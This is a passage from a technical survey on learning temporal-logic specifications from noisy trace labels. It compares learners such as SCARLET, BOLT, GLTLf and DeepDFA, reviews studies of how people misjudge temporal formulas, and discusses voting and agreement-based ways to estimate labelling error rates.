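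SCARLET takes these sequences from the traces instead of trying every possible one. For each formula and trace, it stores the steps at which the formula's last event can happen. In trace D, the robot arrives at step 2 and gets wet at step 3. SCARLET stores step 2 for F goal, then uses a lookup table to find that water is true one step later. It therefore adds "water" after "goal", once with a gap of exactly one step and once with a gap of at least one, and stores step 3 for both new formulas. To find rules about what must always hold, it swaps the positive and negative traces, runs the same search and negates the results.

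Most rules need several of these formulas. *Boolean set cover* is the problem of joining formulas with "and" and "or" so that the result accepts every positive trace and no negative one. In the four robot traces, F goal accepts A, B and D, while X ¬water accepts A, C and D. Joining them with "and" gives a formula that accepts only A and D, the two positive traces. This is another short formula that fits the traces but is wrong, because it lets the robot be wet at every step except step 2.

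SCARLET doesn't use "until", so it can't express the robot's rule directly. With more traces it might return F goal ∧ ¬F(water ∧ F X goal), which means the robot reaches the goal and is never in water before any visit to the goal. This formula differs from the ground truth only when the robot reaches the goal dry, gets wet and then returns to the goal. SCARLET also can't nest "always" and "eventually", so it can't express BayesLTL's response template, G(p → X F q).

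There are too many combinations to try them all, so SCARLET gives each formula a score:

score = (number of traces classified correctly) ÷ (√size + 1)

In each round, the learner joins the five highest-scoring formulas with every formula found so far and keeps any combination that scores higher than the formula it extends.

Wrong labels make longer formulas look less worthwhile. Suppose F a classifies 60% of traces correctly and F a ∧ F b classifies 90% correctly. The longer formula has size five instead of two, so it must match more than 1.34 times as many labels as F a to score higher.

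| Error rate | Labels F a matches | Labels F a ∧ F b matches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 58% | 82% | 1.41 |
| 25% | 55% | 70% | 1.27 |

At an error rate of 25%, SCARLET would drop the longer formula unless its loss was already low enough for it to count as a solution. SCARLET could then fail to find the correct formula if that formula adds a third conjunct.

### "Almost all" and "almost none"

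By default, SCARLET returns only formulas that accept every positive trace and reject every negative one. To tolerate wrong labels, Raha and colleagues relax this requirement and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

In the shorter version of the paper, *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2022), the relaxed test allows a formula to reject at most a fraction κ of the positive traces and accept at most a fraction κ of the negative ones. The longer version instead limits the overall loss to κ, as the MaxSAT learner does.

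The choice between limiting the loss for each label and limiting the overall loss matters when one label is rare. Suppose only 10 of 200 runs are acceptable, and 5% of all labels are wrong at random. On average, 9.5 of the good runs keep their positive label and 9.5 of the bad runs gain one. The ground truth then contradicts half of the positive labels, so a limit of 10% for each label excludes it. A limit of 10% on the overall loss admits the ground truth, whose loss is 5%, but it also admits a formula that rejects every run, because that formula contradicts only the 19 positive labels, or 9.5% of the sample. With such a sample, a user could set a higher limit for the runs labeled positive than for those labeled negative.

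When the formula must fit every label, SCARLET can handle much larger samples than a SAT solver can. Raha and colleagues tested it on 256 samples of 50 to 2,000 traces, with a 15-minute limit on each. SCARLET timed out on 13 samples, compared with 85 for Neider and Gavran's learner. It is an *anytime* algorithm, meaning that it keeps the smallest solution found so far while it looks for a smaller one. Even on the samples where it timed out, it had found a formula. It could learn "a, b and c each happen eventually" from up to 50,000 traces, but when the three events had to happen in order, it failed on samples of 6,000 traces or more.

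The test of the tolerant version gives little evidence of how well it handles wrong labels. Raha and colleagues ran SCARLET and the MaxSAT learner on the same 256 samples with thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%, and SCARLET was clearly faster. They call the samples noisy in a caption but don't describe flipping any labels. They also report only running times, so the test doesn't show whether the formulas were right.

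### A faster learner that fits every label

Bathie and colleagues extended this approach to the full logic, including "until", in a 2025 program called BOLT. BOLT enumerates formulas up to size eight, then switches to Boolean set cover, which combines them using only "and" and "or".

BOLT stores a formula's truth values on a trace as a row of bits, one for each step. On trace B, where the robot wades at step 2, the row for ¬water is 101. Shifting it one place to the left gives 010, the row for X ¬water. If two formulas have identical rows on every trace, BOLT keeps only one. Once it switches to set cover, it needs only the first bit of each row, which shows whether the trace satisfies the formula.

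During set cover, BOLT keeps the 100 formulas of each size that classify the most traces correctly and combines them. If this doesn't produce a solution, it splits the positive or the negative traces in half, solves each part and joins the answers.

BOLT solved 14,374 of 15,595 test samples with a limit of one minute each, and SCARLET solved 11,468. BOLT's formula was no larger than SCARLET's in 98% of cases.

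However, BOLT is an exact learner, so it returns only formulas that agree with every label. The splitting step ensures that it finds one whenever the enumerated formulas can distinguish each positive trace from each negative one. It can therefore find a formula that reproduces every wrong label.

One group of tests suggests that BOLT would often find a formula that fits a sample with a wrong label. Each of the 500 samples in this group has one positive trace and many negative traces that differ from it in only a few bits. A learner faces much the same problem when someone wrongly accepts one bad run among many similar ones. BOLT solved 304 of the samples, while SCARLET solved 3. A time-out can alert the user to wrong labels, but a fast learner can fit those labels before it times out, so the user gets no warning.

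Much of BOLT would still work if it accepted formulas that misclassify some traces. It already counts how many traces each formula classifies correctly, so it could stop once that number was high enough. It also discards a formula if another of the same or smaller size correctly classifies all the same traces, and possibly more. This would still be safe with a threshold, because Bathie and colleagues prove that replacing the discarded formula with the other one never makes a combination of formulas misclassify more traces.

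The splitting step would need more care, because if BOLT splits the positive traces and joins the two answers with "or", the result accepts every negative trace that either answer wrongly accepts. Two answers that each wrongly accept 5% of the negative traces could together accept 10%.

### A temporal formula as a neural network

GLTLf, a learner that Luo and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a *graph neural network* by gradient descent instead of searching for a formula. Gradient descent makes many small changes to the network's weights to reduce its loss. In a graph neural network, each node updates its values using those of its neighbours. In GLTLf, each step of the trace is a node and receives values from the following step.

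Every node holds one number for each subformula, ideally 1 for true and 0 for false. The network calculates each number as a weighted sum plus a constant, then cuts it off below 0 and above 1. With the right weights, this reproduces the rules of the logic exactly:

| Subformula | Weights | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | −1 for φ | 1 |
| φ ∧ ψ | 1 for φ, 1 for ψ | −1 |
| X φ | 1 for φ at the next step | 0 |
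| φ U ψ | 2 for ψ, 1 for φ, 1 for φ U ψ at the next step | −1 |

To evaluate (¬water) U goal on trace B, the network starts at the last step:

- Step 3 (dry, at the goal): 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 2, which it cuts to 1.
- Step 2 (in water): 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.
- Step 1 (dry): 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

The result at step 1 is 0, so the network rejects the trace, as it should.

A learner doesn't know the weights in advance, so GLTLf sets aside 3 to 15 places for unknown subformulas and adjusts their weights until the result at step 1 is close to 1 for positive traces and close to 0 for negative ones. During training, it replaces the sharp cut-offs with gentle slopes, because a flat line wouldn't show which way to change a weight. Penalties push unneeded weights towards zero and keep the others within the table's range.

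### Reading the formula back

The trained weights rarely match any row of the table exactly, so GLTLf gives each possible operator a similarity of 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the trained weights and that operator's ideal weights. It keeps the 100 most similar formulas and chooses the one that agrees with the most training labels, breaking ties by choosing the smallest.

Converting the weights to a formula can change the verdicts. Suppose a subformula for the robot has the weights from Luo and colleagues' worked example: 1.8 for "goal", 1 for "dry", 0.7 for "lit" and 1 for its own value at the next step, with a constant of −1. The closest match is "dry U goal", with a similarity of 1/1.2 = 0.83, followed by "dry ∧ lit", with 0.77. Choosing "dry U goal" rounds 1.8 up to 2 and drops "lit".

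If the lights are on throughout trace B, the network and the formula disagree:

| Step of trace B | Network | "dry U goal" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (dry, at the goal) | 1.8 + 1 + 0.7 + 0 − 1 = 2.5, cut to 1 | 1 |
| 2 (in water) | 0 + 0 + 0.7 + 1 − 1 = 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 (dry) | 0 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 1.4, cut to 1 | 0 |

The network accepts the trace, but the formula rejects it. Conversion removes a mistake in this case, and it could also do so when a wrong label caused the stray weight. But if the network has spread part of the true rule over several moderate weights, conversion loses that part. Luo and colleagues found that the formulas were significantly less accurate than the networks, even when all the labels were correct.

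Wan, Liang and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding* with a successor called TLTLf. Its encodings correspond one-to-one with formulas, so the trained weights can be read directly as a formula. They report up to 7% higher accuracy.

### Transitions that harden during training

*DeepDFA* applies gradient descent to automata. An ordinary DFA is in exactly one state at a time, so its transitions can't be changed by small amounts. DeepDFA instead calculates the probability of being in each state, and gives every transition a probability and every state a probability of accepting.

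For each state and letter, the network learns a score for every possible next state. It divides the scores by a *temperature*, τ, and turns them into probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). Suppose the robot is travelling and steps in water, and the scores for "travelling", "arrived" and "failed" are 1, 0 and 2:

| Temperature | Travelling | Arrived | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
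| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 0.99995 |

As the temperature falls, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the network becomes an ordinary DFA.

To process a step, the network multiplies the probability of each current state by its transition probabilities, then adds up the results. Suppose that before a wet step it assigns probabilities of 0.8 to "travelling" and 0.1 to each of the other states:

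| Current state | To travelling | To arrived | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| travelling (0.8) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| arrived (0.1) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| failed (0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Probability after the step** | **0.21** | **0.17** | **0.62** |

For example, the new probability of "failed" is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62. If "arrived" accepts with probability 0.9 and each of the other two states accepts with probability 0.1, a trace that ends here has an acceptance probability of about 0.24. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to bring this number closer to the label.

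Training starts at a temperature of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999 after each pass through the data, so the temperature is still 0.82 after the maximum of 200 passes. Most of the hardening must therefore come from growth in the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. After training, DeepDFA reads off the transitions at a temperature close to zero and merges equivalent states. The researchers observed that the soft and hard versions were equally accurate once the temperature had fallen to about 0.8, so DeepDFA loses less accuracy in the conversion than GLTLf does.

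Like other automaton learners, DeepDFA has difficulty with large vocabularies, because it needs a score for every combination of letter, current state and next state. With ten propositions and 100 states, that is about ten million scores.

### How the other labels outvote a wrong one

Both networks add up a penalty for every trace, so neither has to match every label. Suppose a network can't distinguish between ten bad runs and gives them all the same output p, and someone has labeled one of them positive by mistake. GLTLf uses squared differences, so the total penalty is 9p² + (1 − p)². DeepDFA uses logarithms, so its total is −9 ln(1 − p) − ln p. Both totals are lowest at p = 0.1, compared with p = 0 if all the labels were correct, so the network still rejects all ten runs.

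This works like the majority vote in Lucas and Reynolds's automaton learner and has the same limits. With ten labels and an error rate of 40%, at least half the labels are wrong 37% of the time.

The vote also depends on the network treating the runs alike, and a network with many spare states may not do so. But DeepDFA needs spare states to train well. For a target with 20 states, it worked best with at least 70.

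### Tests with flipped labels

Most tests of DeepDFA flipped 1% of the labels. At that rate, it reached 100% accuracy on seven standard test languages with two to five states and found automata of the right size, using 315 to 3,423 training strings per language. Five of the test sets had only 20 strings, so the correct sizes are stronger evidence than the accuracy. An exact SAT learner ran out of memory on five of the languages. For the other two, it returned automata with 12 and 10 states instead of 2 and 3, and its accuracy fell to about 95%.

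The results were less clean on larger, randomly generated automata, with about 3,300 to 13,600 training strings:

| Target states | Letters | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 1% flipped | States found, correct labels | States found, 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 93.6% | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 95.1% | 10.6 | 37.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 100% | 99.6% | 14.0 | 14.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 99.9% | 96.0% | 18.7 | 34.9 |
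| 30 | 2 | 100% | 99.6% | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| 30 | 3 | 100% | 98.7% | 28.0 | 55.1 |

The results for correct labels average the best five of ten runs, while those for flipped labels average all ten, so the table overstates the damage from wrong labels. Even so, the automata over three-letter alphabets grew to roughly two to three and a half times their size with correct labels. The network may have used some of its spare states to fit the wrong labels.

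DeepDFA was tested at higher error rates on only one language, which has four states and two letters. With 1,991 training strings, it kept 100% accuracy at error rates of up to 15%, or about 300 wrong labels. This is encouraging, but no LTLf formula can express that language, so it isn't the kind of rule that most of the other learners look for. The training sets were also almost evenly split between positive and negative strings, which makes a majority vote more reliable than with a lopsided sample.

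Another neural learner, NeuralLTLf, was also tested with only 1% of labels wrong. *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) used random formulas over three propositions and flipped ten of the 1,000 trace labels for each formula. In an honours thesis on the method, Walke reports that NeuralLTLf and a MaxSAT variant of Camacho and McIlraith's learner both produced formulas from noisy data on which the exact version timed out. NeuralLTLf could also produce larger formulas than either version of that learner. A test at 1% doesn't show how a tolerant learner would handle labels from people who are wrong 10% of the time.

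GLTLf had the hardest test, in which Luo and colleagues flipped 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels in samples of 250 positive and 250 negative traces. They used 250 hidden formulas and again measured accuracy on fresh, correctly labelled traces. They found GLTLf notably more accurate than BayesLTL, but they report these results only as a graph of averages, on a scale from 68% to 82%.

GLTLf makes many mistakes even when all the labels are correct. In that setting, the largest version of the network averaged 93.5% accuracy for formulas with three operators, but only about 78% for those with nine or more. The average over all sizes was 83%. The MaxSAT tree learner's formulas made no mistakes on the fresh traces, but it solved only 86 of the 250 samples. GLTLf returned a formula for every sample, though for the longer rules it typically misclassified more than a fifth of the traces.

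## How people mislabel traces

Almost all the wrong labels in the experiments so far came from a program that flipped labels at random. There is little direct evidence about the errors people make when they watch a behaviour and judge whether it was acceptable. In the closest studies, people decide whether a formula rules out every bad behaviour or whether a single trace satisfies a formula.

### Checking a formula against every possible behaviour

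*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested 55 adults, most of them volunteers from the general public. Each person judged ten pairs, each consisting of a map and a specification in signal temporal logic. To win, an agent had to reach a target on the map within 30 steps without coming within one square of any stationary opponent. Participants decided whether every route that met the specification would win. The specifications had 43 to 97 symbols. Participants received $15 plus $2 for each correct answer.

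A control group only gave answers. Everyone else had to support an answer of "valid" with three winning routes that met the specification, or an answer of "invalid" with one losing route that met it. For some of these people, a program checked that the routes met the specification.

| Group | Correct answers, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% ± 13 |
| Routes required, not checked | 66% ± 16 |
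| Routes required and checked | 67% ± 16 |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15, and the groups did not differ significantly. Every group did better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the group with checked routes, people could give up and guess after three failed attempts. Hurley and colleagues scored these guesses as wrong, which may have hidden a small benefit.

Luck could explain all of the 15-point standard deviation in people's scores. If everyone had a 65% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, the standard deviation would still be 15 points. The result is no evidence that some people were better at the task than others.

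The 35% figure is not a suitable error rate for labels. A single losing route makes a specification invalid, so people have to think through many routes, whereas someone labelling a trace has only one to judge. If a correct answer depended on eight separate judgements about routes, each with a 5% chance of error, all eight would be right 66% of the time. The study is more relevant to the step after learning, when a user reads the learned formula and decides whether to trust it. Tolerant learners often return slightly wrong formulas, and many users would probably not notice.

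In an earlier experiment, Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) gave 62 people 30 similar questions each. Accuracy was 45% ± 20, and guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 9 points with 30 questions, so these people differed in ability. Experience with formal methods explained little of the difference (its correlation with accuracy was 0.28).

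People also usually judged specifications to be valid, even those that allowed the agent to lose, a pattern that Siu and colleagues call affirmation bias. If people who label traces have the same bias, they will accept bad traces more often than they reject good ones. BayesLTL should be fairly robust to wrongly accepted traces, but in Bayesian specification inference it can take more than a hundred correct acceptances to outweigh a single wrong one.

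People were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Few of the errors may therefore come to light if labellers are asked to mark the labels they doubt, as Janodet and colleagues' confidence oracle would require.

### Judging one trace at a time

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied a task closer to labelling. They collected 728 yes-or-no judgements about whether a short trace satisfies a formula, from 68 students who had taken a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew temporal logic. At least 82 of the answers (11%) were wrong. The researchers did better than the students, with at least 3% of their answers wrong.

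They distinguish a *mistake*, which can happen for any reason, such as tiredness or a slip of the hand, from a *misconception*, which is a wrong idea about what the formula means. Slips are close to random error, while misconceptions produce systematic error. They sorted the 82 wrong answers by the misconception that each one suggested:

| Misreading | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| "φ until ψ" can be true even if ψ never becomes true | 40 |
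| A formula without "eventually" is read as if it had one, or the reverse | 14 |
| "φ until ψ" requires φ to become false when ψ becomes true | 11 |
| "Next" refers to the wrong step | 8 |
| Other | 9 |

Someone with the most common misconception would think that trace C, in which the robot stays dry but never arrives, satisfies (¬water) U goal.

A slip would look like the misconception that the question was meant to catch, but slips can't explain why the errors were so unevenly distributed. The largest group of students gave 64 wrong answers. If these had been spread evenly over the nine questions, about 14 would have been on the two that contain "until", but misreadings of "until" accounted for 38. About half of this group thought that ψ need not happen, as did 9 of the 11 students whom Greenman and colleagues later asked to think aloud.

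A follow-up led by Greenman, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), found very different error rates in different groups:

| Group | Kind of trace | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Students with lectures and a practice exercise, 2023 | finite | 2 of 108 (1.9%) |
| Students with lectures and a practice exercise, 2024 | finite | 3 of 108 (2.8%) |
| Attendees of a research symposium, and some colleagues | finite | 6 of 72 (8.3%) |
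| Beginners who had only a textbook | infinite | 76 of 279 (27.2%) |
| Students in the beginners' course, after a lecture | infinite | 43 of 216 (19.9%) |

The groups answered different questions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. The researchers may also have rushed, since they had 15 minutes at a conference. Still, error rates from 2% to 27% on traces of a few steps suggest that we can't safely assume one value of η for people in general. Practice may lower η, and Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) built an automated tutor that targets these misconceptions.

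Every group did much worse when writing formulas, getting 21% to 66% of the answers wrong. This is a good reason to ask people to label traces instead.

Even these studies differ from ordinary labelling, because the people judged traces against a formula. Someone who labels robot runs usually thinks of the task in words, so they may be misled by English rather than by symbols. In the talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) give the example "the robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most people would expect the motor to stop there, but the formula "on U destination" allows it to keep running. A person could therefore reject a run that satisfies the formula while applying the sentence as most speakers understand it.

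### What a majority vote removes

If several people label each trace, the learner can use the majority label. If each person independently mislabels 25% of traces, the majority of three people is wrong 15.6% of the time and the majority of five is wrong 10.4% of the time.

A misunderstanding that people share doesn't average out in this way. Suppose a quarter of the traces are tricky, and each person mislabels 70% of those and 10% of the rest. The average error rate is again 25%, but voting hardly helps:

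| People per trace | Wrong if all traces are equally hard | Wrong if a quarter are tricky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 23.8% |

Voting corrects nearly all the errors on easy traces but makes the labels on tricky traces less accurate. The share of wrong labels that are on tricky traces rises from 70% with one person per trace to 97% with five. Tolerant learners can handle the random errors that voting removes, but not the systematic errors that remain.

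Majority voting could fail badly when people misread "until". If three people like the students who thought aloud voted on a trace where ψ never happens, and each had a 9 in 11 chance of accepting it, the majority would be wrong 91% of the time.

Angluin's query-based automaton learner shows the same contrast. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues described earlier, it coped with rare random flips but not with errors that followed a counting rule. It also did well when the source of answers changed random letters in a string before judging it, or tossed a coin for every string on which a strict and a lenient automaton disagreed, much as a labeller might guess in borderline cases. A shared misreading of "until" could be even harder to filter out than the counting rule, because a small automaton can reproduce the misreading exactly, while no finite automaton can reproduce a rule that needs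 unlimited counting.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Repeated labels can also show how often people are wrong, even if nobody knows the correct labels. The two-person formula in the section on the MaxSAT learner assumes that both people have the same error rate. With three people, that assumption isn't necessary.

Write a₁₂ for 1 − 2d₁₂, where d₁₂ is the share of traces on which persons 1 and 2 disagree. If errors are independent and equally likely on good and bad traces, a₁₂ = (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂), and the same holds for the other pairs. Combining the three equations gives

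1 − 2η₁ = √(a₁₂ × a₁₃ ÷ a₂₃)

Suppose persons 1 and 2 disagree on 14% of traces, 1 and 3 on 27.5%, and 2 and 3 on 30%. Then a₁₂ = 0.72, a₁₃ = 0.45 and a₂₃ = 0.40, so 1 − 2η₁ = 0.9 and person 1 has an error rate of 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for person 2 and 25% for person 3.

In 1979 Dawid and Skene introduced a more general method, which estimates separate error rates for each kind of trace. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

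1. Take the majority verdict as a first guess at each trace's correct label.
2. Compare each person's verdicts with these guesses to estimate how often that person rejects good traces and passes bad ones.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each trace is acceptable, so that more reliable people count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If people make errors independently, three of them are just enough to estimate everyone's error rates from their votes alone. Three people can vote on a trace in eight ways, and because the shares of these eight patterns add up to one, any seven of them determine the eighth. That gives seven numbers for seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each person and the share of acceptable traces. A fourth person raises the count to 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the extra numbers can be used to check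 whether the errors are independent.

In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues estimate error rates from agreement statistics for any number of classes. They assume that all labellers have the same error rates, that confusing one class with another is as likely as the reverse, and that errors are independent given the correct label. With only two verdicts, their method gives the same estimate as the two-person formula. Affirmation bias would violate the second assumption, and the wide range of scores in Siu and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on the first.

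The independence assumption matters most here, and it fails when people misread a trace in the same way. In the example with tricky traces, two people disagree on 24% of all traces, so the two-person formula gives an error rate of 14%, although the true rate is 25%.

Bucarelli and colleagues also describe a later model, GLAD, that estimates the difficulty of each example as well as the skill of each labeller. This helps with traces that people are unsure how to label. But in GLAD, a competent person does no worse than chance even on the hardest examples, so the model can't represent a trace that most competent people confidently get wrong.

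Two small additions to a labeling task would make agreement more informative. The first is to show people some traces twice. A person will repeat a misreading but probably not a slip, so differences between their two labels mostly measure random error. If each person slips 5% of the time, their two labels for a trace will differ 9.5% of the time. If two such people disagree on 20% of traces, they must be applying different rules to roughly 13% of them. The second addition is to include traces whose correct label the task's designer has already settled, because only these can reveal a misreading that everyone shares.

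Small samples give only rough estimates of the error rate. If two people label 100 traces and disagree on 18, the estimated error rate is 10%, but values from about 5% to 15% are also plausible. With a single labeller, such as the expert in the air-combat exercises, there is no disagreement between people to measure.

### From error rates to κ, α and β

Let r be the share of good traces that people reject, f the share of bad traces that they pass, and g the share of traces that are good. The expected share of wrong labels is gr + (1 − g)f. A user of the MaxSAT learner could set κ to this value plus about two standard deviations, to allow for samples with more errors than average. For BayesLTL, the settings that give each misfit its correct penalty are

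α = f ÷ (f + 1 − r) and β = r ÷ (r + 1 − f)

Suppose people are lenient, with f = 20% and r = 5%, and 40% of 200 traces are good. The settings depend on whether the learner receives one person's labels or the majority verdict of three people with independent errors:

| Labels | Expected share wrong | κ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 14% | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Majority of three | 6.5% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

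Someone who switches to majority verdicts but keeps κ at 0.19 would allow the learner to misfit nearly three times as many labels as are wrong, and it might then return a formula that is too simple.

A shared misreading makes κ too low instead. In the example with tricky traces, the error rate estimated from agreement is 14%, which would again give a threshold of about 0.19. The learner would reject the ground truth because it contradicts about 25% of the labels. The learner might still find another formula that meets the threshold, and its low loss would make the error estimate look correct.

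### When both labellers are right

Some disagreements come from ambiguous English rather than from errors. Greenman and colleagues asked students to write formulas for English sentences, some of which had two sensible readings. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it is off now and on later. In 19 answers, people wrote a correct formula for a reading that Greenman and colleagues hadn't intended. Only one of the 19 came from the round answered by researchers, which had clearer wording, but that group was also smaller and more experienced.

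The household robot's task has the same problem. Suppose one person labels the 1,000 traces in the earlier example according to one reading of the task, another person labels them according to the other reading, and neither makes a mistake. They disagree on the 100 traces in which the robot arrives dry and then gets wet. Each person's rule contradicts 100 of the 2,000 labels, so the two rules fit equally well. If the MaxSAT learner had to choose between them, it would decide what the robot should do by formula size, choosing (¬water) U goal, which has size four, over (F goal) ∧ (G ¬water), which has size six.

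To help detect such cases, the user could mark each trace as disputed or undisputed and have a learner look for a formula that separates the two groups. Here, ((¬water) U goal) ∧ F water would pick out all 100 disputed traces. If slips had caused the disputes, a short formula would be unlikely to fit them so well. The user could then ask both people whether it matters if the robot gets wet after arriving, which could settle all 100 labels.

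If they still disagree, learning a separate specification for each person makes more sense than treating one person's labels as noise. The robot may be able to satisfy both specifications, in this case by staying dry for the whole run.

Prasad and colleagues also use traces to resolve ambiguity. Their method, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas for an English sentence and finds traces that one candidate accepts and another rejects. The user classifies these traces until one candidate remains. If none remains, the program reports a problem. In a study, people with essentially no knowledge of temporal logic made a median of between 8 and 13 classifications for sets of three to nine candidates.

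PICK needs far fewer labels than most learners, but each one matters more. At an error rate of 5%, the chance that every label is correct is 66% for 8 labels and 51% for 13. The error rate may be higher in practice, because PICK selects traces on which plausible readings differ. Asking two people to label each trace would catch many of the mistakes and show whether they have the same rule in mind.

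### Asking for reasons as well as verdicts

A verdict doesn't show which rule someone applied, but a reason sometimes does. If a person rejects trace D because "it stepped in water after arriving", the misreading is obvious from a single label. But someone who rejects trace B "because it got wet" could be applying either rule, since the robot wades before it arrives. Reasons are therefore most useful for traces on which plausible rules differ, and people often dispute those traces.

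In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) present Janaka, a tool that learns from traces and an explanation in English. They point out that a trace with p true at all three steps fits "always p", "eventually p" and "p for the first three steps". Most learners choose the simplest formula, while Janaka uses the explanation to decide which one the designer meant.

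Janaka first asks a language model for several candidate formulas, based on the traces and the explanation. It then scores how well each one fits the traces, on a scale with intermediate values. If the best score is high enough, Janaka returns that formula. Otherwise it replaces some parts of the best candidates with blanks and has a constraint solver fill them to improve the fit.

In one example, a designer explains that whenever users log in, they stay logged in until they log out or the session expires. ChatGPT's formula had the right propositions but began with "eventually" instead of "always". Any trace with a step at which nobody logs in satisfies that formula, so it barely constrains the app's behavior. The repaired formula began with "always".

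In 12 of 17 case studies, Janaka produced better formulas than the language model alone. Adding traces to the explanation improved the model's own answers in 10 cases and made no difference in three. The experiments used a version of ChatGPT that is now well out of date, and current models would probably need fewer repairs.

Gupta and colleagues gave Janaka only examples of correct behaviour, so the experiments don't show whether explanations help when some labels are wrong. A slip in labelling one trace wouldn't change the explanation, so if a formula fit the explanation but contradicted a few labels, the user would know to check those labels. Misreading the rule, however, would probably affect both. The explanation would then agree with the wrong labels, and the mistake would be found only if someone who knew the intended rule read the explanation.
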